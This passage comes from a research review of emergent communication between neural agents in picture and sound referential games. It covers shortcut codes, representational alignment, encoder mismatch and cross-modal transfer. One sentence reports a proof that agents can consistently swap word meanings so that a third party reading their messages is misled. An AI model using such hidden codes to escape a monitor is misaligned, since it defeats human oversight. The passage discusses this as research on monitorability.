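Bouchacourt and Baroni used 100 photographs of each kind of object. A frozen VGG network, trained to recognise object categories from labelled photographs, turned each picture into 4,096 features for both agents. Each agent passed the features through its own trainable layer, where Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar the pictures were. The vocabulary had 100 symbols.

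They trained agents on both versions of the original game, one where both agents see the same pictures and one where they see different ones. They ran each version from 100 random starting points and counted a run as successful if the agents won at least 80% of validation games. They expected both agents to preserve the similarities among kinds of object, since the VGG features already separate those kinds well.

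| Runs | RSA, speaker with listener | RSA, speaker with input | RSA, listener with input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures, 96 successful | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same pictures, 4 failed | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different pictures, 19 successful | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different pictures, 81 failed | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The successful agents came to match each other almost perfectly, but not the features they had started from. In the same-picture game, the speaker's layer moved towards the input for the first few hundred games, then drifted away as the agents began to succeed. The failed pairs stayed closer to the input, which suggests that drifting away helped the others communicate. But only four runs failed, and in the different-picture game the failed pairs were slightly further from the input than the successful ones. The agents in those failed pairs also reached an RSA of 0.74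 with each other, so agents can develop fairly similar internal representations and still communicate badly.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image features with vectors of random numbers. If an agent's symbols stood for concepts such as dogs and chairs, the agent should not have been able to communicate about these vectors.

| Games won in testing (chance is 50%) | Same pictures | Different pictures | Random noise |
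|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Trained on different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Both pairs of agents did very well on noise, and the pair trained on different pictures did better on noise than in the game it was trained on. These scores come from the best run of each version, so they show that such results are possible but not how often they occur.

### Why a comparison is enough

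Both agents could see both candidates. Suppose each agent computes one number from each picture, such as its average brightness. The speaker sends "a" if the target has the higher number and "b" if it has the lower, and the listener chooses accordingly. They win every game in which the numbers differ, whatever the pictures show. The same rule works on noise, because two random vectors almost never give the same number.

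A further test supports this explanation. Bouchacourt and Baroni showed the speaker 1,000 pairs of noise vectors, first with one vector as the target and then with the other. The speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. A speaker that named each vector without regard to the other would change its symbol in at most 99% of pairs, because with 100 symbols, two independent vectors would share a name at least 1% of the time. In the original experiment this type of speaker used only 38 of its 100 symbols, which would lower the limit to about 97%.

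The noise test shows that the agents compare the two inputs, but it does not show which property they use. They would succeed on noise even if they judged which picture looked more like an animal, because one random vector always lies further in the "animal" direction than the other. Bouchacourt and Baroni's view that the agents relied on low-level properties therefore needs support from how the agents treated real photographs.

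### Had the agents formed categories?

The drift may have a more benign explanation. The two pictures in a game always showed different kinds of object, so the agents never had to tell one dog from another. They might have learned to treat all dogs alike, as people become less sensitive to differences within a familiar category. That would lower the RSA with the input even if the agents had learned the right concepts.

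In that case, pictures of the same kind of object should have moved closer together, but Bouchacourt and Baroni found that they moved further apart. In the VGG features, two pictures of the same kind of object were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair. In the speaker's layer, the figure was 0.57 after the same-picture game and 1.07 after the different-picture game. The similarity of two avocado photographs fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 for the speaker, while that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

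Similarity within broader classes, such as mammals and furniture, fell from 0.61 to 0.30 in the same-picture game but rose to 0.75 in the different-picture game. Seeing different pictures may therefore have pushed the agents slightly towards general categories.

Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents had not extracted any concept-level information, which seems too strong. An agent cannot win 83% of games about pictures its partner has never seen unless it uses something that pictures of the same object have in common. The example of a single number gives a rough idea of how much. Let *r* be the share of the variation in this number that depends on the kind of object, with the rest varying independently from picture to picture. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the two agents will rank their pairs in the same order with probability

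1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

To win 83% of games, *r* would have to be about 0.86, and even the 72% reached by agents trained on the same pictures would require about 0.64. The common property need not be one that people would call a concept. For example, ships usually appear against water, so background colour would help to pick them out. The evidence thus supports the weaker conclusion that the agents kept enough information about objects to win but lost much of the conceptual structure they had received from VGG.

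### Hiding the distractor is not enough

A speaker that sees only the target cannot compare it with the distractor. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) tested such speakers with a newer frozen encoder, DINOv2, training agents from 15 random starting points on photographs of everyday scenes. The agents' trainable layers again became more similar to each other and less similar to the encoder's features, and the agents still performed above chance on noise. A speaker that cannot see the distractor can still report low-level properties of the target, as in the earlier example of five bright or dark pixels.

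Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tried to stop the drift directly, by adding a penalty to the training error:

(1 − RSA of speaker with listener) + (1 − RSA of speaker with input) + (1 − RSA of listener with input).

The penalty kept both agents close to their input without reducing their success. However, they still did better than chance on noise, and they got no better at a harder test, Winoground, whose picture pairs show the same things in different relations, such as a tree fallen on a car and a car crashed into a tree. The penalty acts on the layer that feeds the messages, not the messages themselves, so a speaker can preserve all the similarities among pictures and still mention only a small part of what it preserves. The penalty also requires access to both agents' inner layers during training, which would not be available if the agents had different owners.

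### More distractors and altered views

A listener with many candidates needs a more informative message, but the extra information can be about the object's position in the picture rather than the object itself. In their 2018 experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues trained agents from raw pixels on computer-generated scenes, each with one coloured shape. With one distractor, the agents won 93% of test games using 13 messages that had no clear relation to the object's properties. With 19 distractors, they won 94% using 1,068 messages, whose beginnings and endings gave the object's horizontal and vertical position. In a third version, with one distractor and the object moved to a different place in the listener's picture, position no longer helped. The agents won 86% of those games using eight messages, mainly for colour.

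*Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) combined both changes on a much larger scale, using 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 categories. The speaker saw only the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the listener had to find the target among 127 distractors. In half of the experiments, each agent received its own randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred version of every picture. These alterations came from methods that train vision networks without labels. The paper also compared agents that shared an encoder with agents that each trained their own.

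| Training | New pictures, familiar categories | New categories | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical views, separate encoders | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Identical views, shared encoder | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered views, separate encoders | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered views, shared encoder | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

When the agents saw identical views, their code worked on noise even with 127 distractors, where guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. Success on noise fell exactly to chance when the views were altered. Mahaut and colleagues later found that agents with different frozen encoders also performed at chance on noise. Altering the views lowered success by about ten percentage points on familiar categories and nearly twenty on new ones, presumably because the agents could no longer rely on exact pixel values.

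Dessì and colleagues also looked at which pictures received the same symbol, because a code that fails on noise does not necessarily describe objects. Some symbols used by the agents with altered views and separate encoders covered recognisable groups, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors. Others covered looser groups, such as things that glow in the dark. These groups rarely match a single English word.

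Dessì and colleagues report a normalised mutual information between symbols and category labels of 0.58 for these agents and 0.50 for agents with identical views and separate encoders. The measure runs from 0 to 1, but it does not correct for chance. Randomly assigning 2,048 equally common symbols to 50,000 pictures from 1,000 equally large categories would give a score of about 0.5. Their significance test is more informative. With it, they found a real association with categories in both cases, but none for agents with identical views and a shared encoder. The agents with identical views and separate encoders therefore had some category information in their symbols even though they won 43% of games on noise, so success on noise does not rule out conceptual content.

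The clearest evidence comes from a simple classifier that Dessì and colleagues fitted to the features learned by the speaker's encoder. It named the correct category out of 1,000 for about 60% of pictures when the agents had trained with altered views, and for less than 5% when they had trained with identical views. Altered views thus changed what the agents perceived as well as what they communicated. But these agents were free to develop similar perceptions, and they did, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between the speaker's and listener's picture similarities. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when two agents perceive differently and can't adapt.

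### Different pictures and whole sets

An altered photograph of a dog still shows the same dog. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, went further and made agents communicate about sets of objects. In their reference game, both agents saw the same pictures and the speaker had to identify one object. In the set game, the pictures were also shared, but the targets were several different members of a concept, such as red triangles. In the concept game, each agent saw its own examples of the concept. Mu and Goodman used adjusted mutual information to measure how closely messages matched concepts, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 a perfect match.

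| Data | Game | Accuracy, familiar / new concepts | Match between messages and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Reference | 97% / 98% | 0.04 |
| | Set | 92% / 87% | 0.59 |
| | Concept | 88% / 75% | 0.66 |
| Birds | Reference | 93% / 89% | 0.05 |
| | Set | 89% / 78% | 0.17 |
| | Concept | 88% / 73% | 0.26 |

The agents' messages matched concepts most closely in the games where the agents were least successful. For coloured shapes, most of the improvement came from having to describe a set, since the match between messages and concepts was already 0.59 when both agents saw the same pictures. When each game had only one target, giving the agents separate pictures made the language more systematic for birds but not for shapes. The comparison is somewhat biased against the reference game, particularly for birds, because a "concept" meant the attributes of an individual bird in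 that game but a species in the other two.

Giving the speaker and listener different pictures seems to improve the visual features they learn. *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication* (2023) found this improvement, while variety in the dataset alone made no difference. But the resulting code may apply only to the categories used in training. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), the speaker saw one photograph and the listener had to choose the matching category from five. After training on 80 categories, the agents were right 27.5% of the time on 20 new ones, against 20% for guessing. Matching the raw DINOv2 features directly, without messages, gave 50.2%. The features were therefore good enough to tell the new categories apart, but the agents had learned something like a list of code words for the old ones.

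In these games, researchers also decide which pictures belong together. If the messages then follow human categories, that is partly because the reward was based on those categories.

### Rewarding closeness instead of the right choice

*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the objective. It compares discrimination, the usual referential game, with reconstruction, in which the listener produces its own version of the target and the error is the squared distance between the two. The reconstruction game analysed by Rita and colleagues, by contrast, penalises all wrong guesses equally, however far they are from the target.

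Ben Zion and colleagues call a code semantically consistent if two inputs that receive the same message are, on average, closer together than two inputs drawn at random. In symbols, for an input *X* and a message *M*,

E[Var(X | M)] < Var(X).

A code is semantically consistent if its messages explain at least some of the variation in the inputs. With reconstruction, every optimal code is provably consistent in this sense, provided that the listener can learn any rule and at least one consistent code is available. With discrimination, an optimal code may be completely inconsistent.

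In reconstruction, the listener's best answer to a message is the average of all inputs that receive it. The remaining error is the variation among those inputs, so the best speaker groups similar inputs together. In discrimination with one distractor, the listener has to guess only when both candidates receive the same message. If P(m) is the probability of message *m*, this happens with probability Σ P(m)². The sum depends only on how often the speaker uses each message, not on which inputs share it.

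Ben Zion and colleagues give an example with six messages and twelve equally likely inputs, the numbers 1 to 6 and −1 to −6. One code gives each number the same message as its opposite, so that 6 shares a message with −6. The table compares this code with one that pairs neighbours, such as 5 and 6.

| Code | Games won against one distractor | Average squared distance within a message | Smallest reconstruction error |
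|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites share a message | 92% | 30.3 | 15.2 |
| Neighbours share a message | 92% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The average squared distance between any two of the numbers is also 30.3, so by this measure the code of opposites is no better than random grouping. It is still optimal for discrimination, but it is useless for reconstruction because every pair, such as 6 and −6, averages 0, and the listener would do just as well without a message.

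The theorem establishes what discrimination allows, but not what it usually produces. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on images of simple shapes, with four-symbol messages and 40 distractors. They measured the variation among images that received the same message, and compared it with the variation when the messages were shuffled among the images. The variation was 48% lower than with shuffled messages for agents trained on reconstruction, and 18% lower for agents trained on discrimination. On handwritten digits the reductions were 64% and 31%. The discriminating agents were therefore semantically consistent too, but less so. They picked out the correct shape image 62% of the time, against 32% for the reconstructing agents, although the reconstructing agents did better on digits.

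The choice of distractors also affects whether messages encode categories. If distractors never come from the target's category, an optimal discrimination code tends to follow categories, because the listener never has to tell apart two members of the same category. Ben Zion and colleagues expect messages to carry little information about categories if the distractors always come from the target's category, since all the candidates then share it.

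A follow-up from the same group, *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), only partly supports this. Levy, Paradise and colleagues trained a system to translate agents' messages into English without any matched messages and captions, and scored the translations out of 100 by their overlap with human captions. Messages from games whose distractors all came from different categories scored highest, at 9.2. But games with distractors from the target's own category came second, at 7.4, ahead of games with random distractors, at 6.9. Messages from untrained agents scored below 0.1. All of these scores are low, and the translations usually captured the main object or theme but not the details.

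Successful reconstruction does not make a code understandable to anyone other than the speaker and listener. Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can show which words carry which meanings. If the speaker swaps its words consistently and the listener swaps them back, the score stays the same, but a third party who reads the words in their usual sense will be misled.

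Whether a code counts as semantic under Ben Zion and colleagues' definition also depends on how one measures distance between inputs. The definition assumes that nearby inputs have similar meanings, which they acknowledge may not hold for raw pixels. A code that groups pictures by brightness could satisfy the definition without distinguishing a dog from a chair. The theorem therefore guarantees that a code fits a feature space to some degree, but not that it carries conceptual content. When the agents have different encoders, the best code also depends on whose feature space defines the error. If the listener has to reconstruct its own features of the target, the best code is the one that explains most of the variation in the listener's perception, even if it leaves out what matters most in the speaker's.

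## Different encoders and different senses under a shared reward

Two agents with different frozen encoders can learn to play the referential game almost perfectly. Mahaut and colleagues showed this with seven vision networks. Five had learned to classify the same labelled photographs from ImageNet but differed in architecture. The sixth had learned from another collection, COCO, and the seventh, DINO, had learned from ImageNet without labels. On the kinds of pictures used in training, it hardly mattered which networks the agents had. On unfamiliar pictures, agents with different networks often did much worse than agents with the same one.

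### Near-perfect scores on familiar pictures

The speaker's vision network turns the target into a feature vector, and one trainable layer compresses that vector into a message of 16 or 64 numbers. The listener runs all 64 candidates through its own network and then through two trainable layers, which give each candidate a vector with as many numbers as the message. It picks the candidate whose vector has the smallest angle to the message, where random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

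Mahaut and colleagues separately trained 7 pairs with matching encoders and 42 with different encoders. They also trained a population of seven speakers and seven listeners, drawing a random pair at each step, then tested all 49 combinations.

| Agents | Accuracy, 16 numbers | Accuracy, 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Same encoder | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Different encoders | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Population | 96.8% | 98.2% |

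With short messages, pairs of agents with different encoders scored four percentage points lower than pairs with the same encoder. The gap disappeared with longer messages, where the mixed pairs' slight lead was smaller than the spread between pairs.

The agents had to learn this because their encoders did not already sort pictures into matching categories. Mahaut and colleagues tested this by clustering the pictures by each encoder's features and using the target's cluster as the message, without training the agents to communicate. Two agents with the same encoder won 49.8% of games. When the encoders differed, the agents barely did better than guessing, even though the experimenters tried several ways of matching one agent's clusters to the other's.

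An RSA comparison found no significant correlation between the similarity of two agents' encoders and either accuracy or learning time. In the captioning game of Ochiai and colleagues, by contrast, a larger mismatch did harm. The lack of correlation in the RSA comparison is only weak evidence that similarity doesn't matter, because nearly every pair scored close to the maximum, leaving little variation to explain. The least accurate pairs in the population combined the COCO network with ViT-B or DINO, which differ from it in both architecture and training pictures. But the COCO network may just have been poorly suited to ImageNet photographs. Two agents that both used it needed 29 passes through the training pictures to learn to communicate, compared with an average of nine for pairs with matching encoders.

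The effect of a weak encoder is easy to confuse with the effect of a mismatch between encoders. In *Influence of image encoders and image features transformations in emergent communication*, Vanderplaetse, Dupont and Siebert gave all the agents in a run the same encoder, so there was no mismatch. With one of the encoders, accuracy still ranged from 19% to 62%, depending only on how the agents processed its features. In the design of Mahaut and colleagues, one weak network would affect one in seven of the matching pairs but two in seven of the mixed pairs. The mixed pairs could therefore have lower average accuracy even if mismatch did no harm.

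### Unfamiliar pictures

Mahaut and colleagues then tested the agents, without further training, on pictures unlike those they had trained on. One test used 52 new categories, such as trees and human professions, unrelated to those in ImageNet. Others used scenes, close-ups of celebrities' faces, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small, blurry pictures of objects. A further test used familiar categories but made the choice harder by drawing all 32 candidates from a single category, such as magpies.

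| Test | Numbers per message | Same encoder | Different encoders | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New categories | 16 | 90.5% | 62.9% | 72.2% |
| New categories | 64 | 94.8% | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| Single familiar category | 16 | 47.2% | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| Single familiar category | 64 | 47.4% | 48.6% | 36.5% |
| Scenes | 64 | 100% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| Faces | 64 | 98.1% | 48.1% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64 | 80.5% | 25.8% | 27.8% |

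On faces, the scores of the seven matching pairs had a standard deviation of only two points, so none of them can have fallen much below 93%. Every encoder therefore supplied enough information to tell the faces apart, and a weak network cannot explain the mixed pairs' lower scores. When the encoders differed, much of that information did not reach the listener in a usable form. The same reasoning applies to new categories with short messages, where no matching pair can have scored below about 70% but the mixed pairs averaged 62.9%.

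Mahaut and colleagues suggest that agents with different encoders are less likely to settle on the low-level features that help to separate very similar pictures. If this fully explained the gap between mixed and matching pairs, mixed pairs should also have trouble telling one magpie from another, but with 64 numbers they scored 48.6% against 47.4% for matching pairs. The gap seems to depend more on how unfamiliar the pictures are than on how similar they are to each other.

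This is probably because agents with different encoders have to learn to translate between two feature spaces, and they learn this only for the kinds of variation in the training pictures. Faces vary in ways that ImageNet photographs seldom do, so the agents have had little chance to learn which differences in one space correspond to which in the other. Agents with the same encoder start from identical features, so what they learn on dogs and cars is more likely to work on faces. Scenes may have been less difficult because, as Mahaut and colleagues point out, many contain familiar objects.

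Two changes to the training did not close the gap. The first was to crop, recolour and blur the pictures at random, as Dessì and colleagues had done with agents that trained their own encoders. Here it lowered accuracy on new categories to 61% for matching pairs and 53% for mixed ones. Mahaut and colleagues think the frozen encoders already ignored most low-level detail, so the alterations only made the task harder for the small trainable layers. The second was to use distractors that resembled the target pixel by pixel. Matching pairs then reached 97% on new categories, but mixed pairs reached only 68%.

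### Newcomers and a common code

An agent with a different encoder can learn an existing code quickly. Mahaut and colleagues added one new speaker or listener to a trained pair or population and froze the other agents' layers so that only the newcomer could learn. With 64 numbers per message, every newcomer reached at least 90% accuracy. Agents based on four architectures not used in the earlier experiments passed 95% after a single pass through the training pictures. Newcomers also learned the existing code faster than a whole population developed one from scratch.

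The code therefore does not depend on the quirks of two particular encoders, but it may still describe pictures mainly as the original speaker perceives them. A new listener has to learn which message the speaker would send for each candidate. It can do this even if the code closely follows the speaker's perception, as long as the listener's own features contain the necessary information.

Speakers trained in a population developed a common code, sending very similar messages for the same picture. Speakers from separately trained pairs did not, and their messages for the same picture differed about as much as one speaker's messages for two different pictures. Mahaut and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to name the 52 new categories from one population speaker's messages, then applied it unchanged to the other speakers' messages. Depending on which speaker the classifier had learned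 from, its accuracy was between 77% and 90% on that speaker's own messages and averaged between 83% and 90% on the others'.

This may seem surprising, because speakers kept using different symbols in the discrete-code experiment described earlier, where speakers and listeners were also separate agents. The listener's design probably explains the difference. With continuous messages, the listener compares the message directly with its vector for each candidate and has no trainable part that interprets messages. Each listener has only one vector per picture, so all speakers have to aim for it. With discrete messages, the listener has a trainable reader that can map several symbols to the same meaning, and Mahaut and colleagues informally saw separate codes develop in that case.

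### What the messages describe

The agents performed at chance on random noise, so they did not rely on the kind of shortcut that Bouchacourt and Baroni had found. To see what the messages captured, Mahaut and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on messages from a VGG speaker to a ViT listener. This network learns to rebuild each message from a few features, here chosen from 1,024, in the hope that each feature will have a clear meaning. The researchers then looked at which pictures had messages closest to each feature.

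One feature grouped images of black dogs of several breeds on white backgrounds, including a drawing. Another grouped cups, glasses and other food containers, a third grouped aeroplanes, and a fourth mixed vehicles with large animals. When the experimenters applied the black-dog feature to scenes, it picked out dark objects against snow, tablecloths and other pale surfaces. Among the portraits, it mostly picked out dark backgrounds and dark-skinned people. The feature may therefore represent a combination of colours common in photographs of black dogs, rather than dogs themselves.

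The agents' mistakes are better evidence of conceptual content. When a pair from the population chose the wrong picture, that picture usually belonged to the target's category. In one game the target was a drawing of a rocket and the listener chose a photograph of a rocket. With 63 distractors drawn from 1,000 categories, only about 6% of games should include another picture from the target's category, so random errors would rarely follow this pattern. However, the concepts may have come from the encoders, because both encoders in this pair had learned to classify ImageNet photographs by human labels before the agents exchanged any messages.

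Mahaut and colleagues also altered the pictures after training, in the same way for both agents. Removing or changing the colour, or resizing the pictures, reduced success only a little, while blurring reduced it much more. They note that blurring the pictures also makes it hard for people to recognise what they show. But blurring removes texture as well as the shape of objects, so a code based on texture would fail too. The test is more informative about colour, which the agents evidently did not need much.

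### One symbol instead of many numbers

The high scores with continuous messages may not carry over to captions, which consist of discrete tokens. Mahaut and colleagues repeated the main experiments with each message limited to a single symbol from a vocabulary of 256.

| Agents | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Same encoder | 78.2% | 43.2% |
| Different encoders | 71.1% | 29.1% |
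| Population | 62.4% | 25.8% |

Part of the drop was unavoidable, because with 256 equally common symbols a distractor will sometimes have the same symbol as the target. Even perfect agents can then win only about 89% of games. A vocabulary of 8,192 symbols raises this limit to nearly 100%, but the population reached only 78.5% with it, so the agents evidently had trouble learning to use the symbols. Agents trained with REINFORCE, which does not pass gradients through the message, performed close to chance, and agents that sent sequences of up to ten symbols never did better than guessing.

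Converting a finished continuous code into a discrete one also failed. Rounding every number in the messages to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy almost to chance, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05 reduced it by 22%. The agents relied on precise values, so their success does not show that they could have fitted the same information into a caption. This reliance also makes the result hard to compare with the captioning game, where each message is five tokens long.

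### Do trained encoders already resemble each other?

Mahaut and colleagues suspect that communication was easy because the networks had already learned to extract similar features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose more broadly that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, even when they learn from different data and for different purposes. They argue mainly that few representations suit many tasks at once, so networks that can do more tasks should have more similar representations.

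Huh and colleagues measured the similarity of two feature spaces by finding each picture's nearest neighbours in both and calculating the share that the two lists had in common. Among 78 vision networks, those that did better on a range of visual tasks shared more neighbours with each other. The same measure can compare a vision network with a language model, by giving the vision network pictures and the language model their captions. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision networks. Huh and colleagues accept that different senses may limit convergence because they capture different information. Touch, for instance, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

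Much of the later debate concerns how to measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger networks can appear more similar than they are. Longer feature vectors raise some similarity scores even when the features are unrelated. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best score among them tends to be higher by chance. To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the items in one network, reran the whole comparison each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

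Gröger and colleagues looked at how closely a language model's ability tracked its similarity to vision networks. The correction lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities, but it stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on shared neighbours. They conclude that networks come to agree on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. This matters for fit to own perception as measured by RSA, because RSA compares distances across the whole collection, not just between nearest neighbours.

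Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Earlier tests used only 1,024 captioned pictures, so the ten nearest neighbours of a car might include almost anything with wheels. With 15 million items, the nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose for a vision network, but captions about the same make for a language model. The overlap in neighbours between the two kinds of network dropped from 13.5% to 0.8%, while pairs of networks that worked with the same kind of input still scored between 35% and 62%.

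The most recent results support a limited form of convergence. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that better language models still agree more with vision networks if the captions are detailed and accurate. On Wikipedia pictures, however, the highest overlap between a vision network and a language model was 14%, compared with 54% between two vision networks. The most similar layers were never the final ones. Mahaut and colleagues took their features from the end of each network, where the encoders may have been less alike than in earlier layers.

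*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) stresses that how similar two networks appear also depends on the inputs. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) shows that researchers can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language networks by their choice of pictures. The DINOv2 and MAE vision networks that Ochiai and colleagues paired both learned from photographs, but their patterns of distances are almost unrelated.

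Success in the referential game doesn't show that two encoders represent pictures similarly, because the trainable layers can compensate for large differences between them. The game with continuous messages resembles model stitching, in which researchers connect the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer. That layer, like the matrix that turned agent A's feature space into B's in the earlier example, can connect encoders that differ in which pictures they represent as similar, as long as both encode the information the task requires.

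*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on the error of a stitched network from how similar the two representations are, so similar encoders should be easy to connect. However, encoders that are easy to connect need not be similar. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that stitching can make two networks seem similar when they rely on different cues. One network might recognise a ship by its hull and another by the water around it, and a network stitched from the two could still name ships correctly.

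Prior resemblance thus plausibly explains part of the high scores on ImageNet photographs, but the experiment does not establish this. The clusters that couldn't be matched across encoders and the poor results on faces suggest that the resemblance was far from complete.

### From pictures to descriptions

Agents with different senses share no raw details. In *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game*, Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues (2017) gave the speaker a photograph of a mammal and the listener a written description of every mammal in the game. They compare this to recognising a tiger for the first time after learning that it is a big cat with stripes.

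The agents exchanged binary messages. After each message from the speaker, the listener could choose a description or reply, and an exchange could last up to ten rounds. Both encoders were frozen. One was a vision network, and the other averaged ready-made vectors for the words in a description.

With 32 bits per message, the listener picked the correct animal from 60 familiar mammals 86.0% of the time and had it among its top six guesses 96.6% of the time. Exchanges lasted longer for animals that a separate image classifier recognised less well (the correlation between the classifier's score and the length of the exchange was −0.81). Performance was much worse when Evtimova and colleagues trained only the listener, so the speaker had to learn which properties of the picture to communicate.

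The code was of limited use for new animals. The experimenters added ten mammals that the agents had not encountered in training, so the listener had 70 descriptions to choose from. The right one was among its top seven guesses up to 45% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Shorter messages did about as well as longer ones on familiar mammals but worse on new ones. Evtimova and colleagues suggest that agents with few bits develop a code specialised for the animals they know, while longer messages leave room for descriptions that also apply to others. This resembles the result for vision networks, where going from 16 to 64 numbers helped mainly with unfamiliar pictures.

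Evtimova and colleagues did not train a comparable pair of agents that shared a sense, so their results do not show how much having different senses reduced performance.

### From sounds to pictures

Pitzer and Mihai added this comparison by adapting the same game so that the speaker received a sound and the listener had to find either the matching picture or a matching sound. The main experiments used six shapes, such as a heart and a star, each with its own characteristic waveform. The pictures varied at random in colour, size, position and rotation, and the sounds in frequency and loudness. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

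| Bits per message | Accuracy, sound to picture | Accuracy, sound to sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 81% | 82% |
| 30 | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 85% | 87% |

With five-bit messages, the agents with different senses were 17 points less accurate, but the gap nearly disappeared as messages got longer. When the listener had to find a picture, the entropy of its guesses, a measure of its uncertainty, was twice as high at five bits and still about 40% higher at 50 bits. Pitzer and Mihai compare the mismatch to noise on a telephone line, which a longer message can overcome.

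Five bits allow 32 different messages, more than enough to name six shapes, so the agents with different senses presumably had more difficulty learning to use the channel efficiently. The evidence for this is thin, because the large gap appears at only one message length and the results have no error bars. The accuracy of the agents that shared a sense fell from 87% to 82% when their messages grew from five to ten bits, which suggests that differences of several points can arise by chance.

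### Details that the listener cannot use

The frequency of a sound was unrelated to the colour, size or position of the matching picture, so a listener with pictures had no use for it. The speaker's messages still reflected it. Pitzer and Mihai varied the frequency while holding the sound's other properties constant, then plotted the messages so that similar ones appeared close together. Messages about low-frequency sounds formed clusters, which were clearer when the listener also worked with sounds but remained when it worked with pictures. Changes in loudness had little effect on the messages.

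A second experiment suggests which parts of the messages might carry this information. In the messages for a given shape, some bits almost always had the same value and others varied. Flipping the stable bits sharply reduced accuracy in both versions of the game. Flipping the variable bits had little effect, though it did more harm when the listener worked with sounds than when it worked with pictures. Pitzer and Mihai suggest that the variable bits carry fine details of the speaker's perception, and that a listener that works with pictures is less sensitive to them. If so, these details contribute to the fit between the speaker's messages and its own perception but not to transfer.

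The shared reward neither requires these details nor penalises them if the listener can identify the shape. The speaker computes its messages from features that vary with frequency, so some trace of frequency may remain because nothing in training removes it. Lowe and colleagues had found a similar side effect in agents whose signals reflected their next action even when nobody received those signals. Determining whether training preserved the trace or merely failed to erase it would require comparing these messages with those of an untrained speaker. The evidence consists of plots, which show some structure but do not measure how closely the messages follow the speaker's perception.

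*You See, I Hear* (Pitzer and Mihai, 2025), an earlier summary of the work, reports similar but weaker patterns with recorded sounds and photographs. The sounds and photographs in that experiment sometimes matched only loosely, as when barking dogs were paired with pictures of wolves.

The messages that the speaker and the listener sent for the same shape had almost nothing in common, and Pitzer and Mihai conclude that each agent developed its own code. But the speaker's job was to describe a sound, while the listener's replies depended partly on the other candidates and on how certain it was. Two people who speak the same language also use different words when one asks "Does it have stripes?" and the other answers "Yes". So the low agreement does not show that the agents would describe the same object differently, although they had no reason in the game to describe it the same way.

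### Learning to talk to a new partner

Finally, Pitzer and Mihai took a speaker that had trained with a picture listener and paired it with a sound listener from another run. They trained the new pair together and kept checking how well the speaker still communicated with its old partner.

| Passes through the training data with the new partner | Accuracy with the old partner (pictures) | Accuracy with the new partner (sounds) |
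|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| 15 | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 20 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 71.2% | 84.2% |

At first, the new pair did worse than random guessing among six shapes, which can happen when a listener consistently links messages to the wrong shapes. This shouldn't be blamed on the senses, because the speaker and its new listener both worked with sounds, and agents from separate runs usually fail to understand each other even when they perceive alike. A useful control would have been a speaker that trained with one sound listener and then was paired with another. Without it, the experiment can't show whether learning to communicate with pictures made the speaker's code harder for a sound listener to learn.

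As the speaker adapted to the new listener, it got worse at communicating with the old one. After 15 passes it had lost about five points with the old listener but communicated fairly well with both. After 100 passes it had lost eleven. At 15 passes, the new listener's accuracy rose sharply after the first exchange of messages. Pitzer and Mihai suggest that the listener's first reply may help the speaker identify which listener it is talking to and adjust its messages. A speaker that did this perfectly could keep a separate code for each listener, but the continuing losses with the old listener show that this speaker could not.

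## Experiments that vary perception on purpose or let it change

The vision networks that Mahaut and colleagues combined differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused which effect. In *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) built encoders that differ mainly in which objects they represent as similar. They first froze the encoders to study how perception shapes messages. They then studied how messages shape perception by letting the encoders learn.

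### Making a network treat red things as alike

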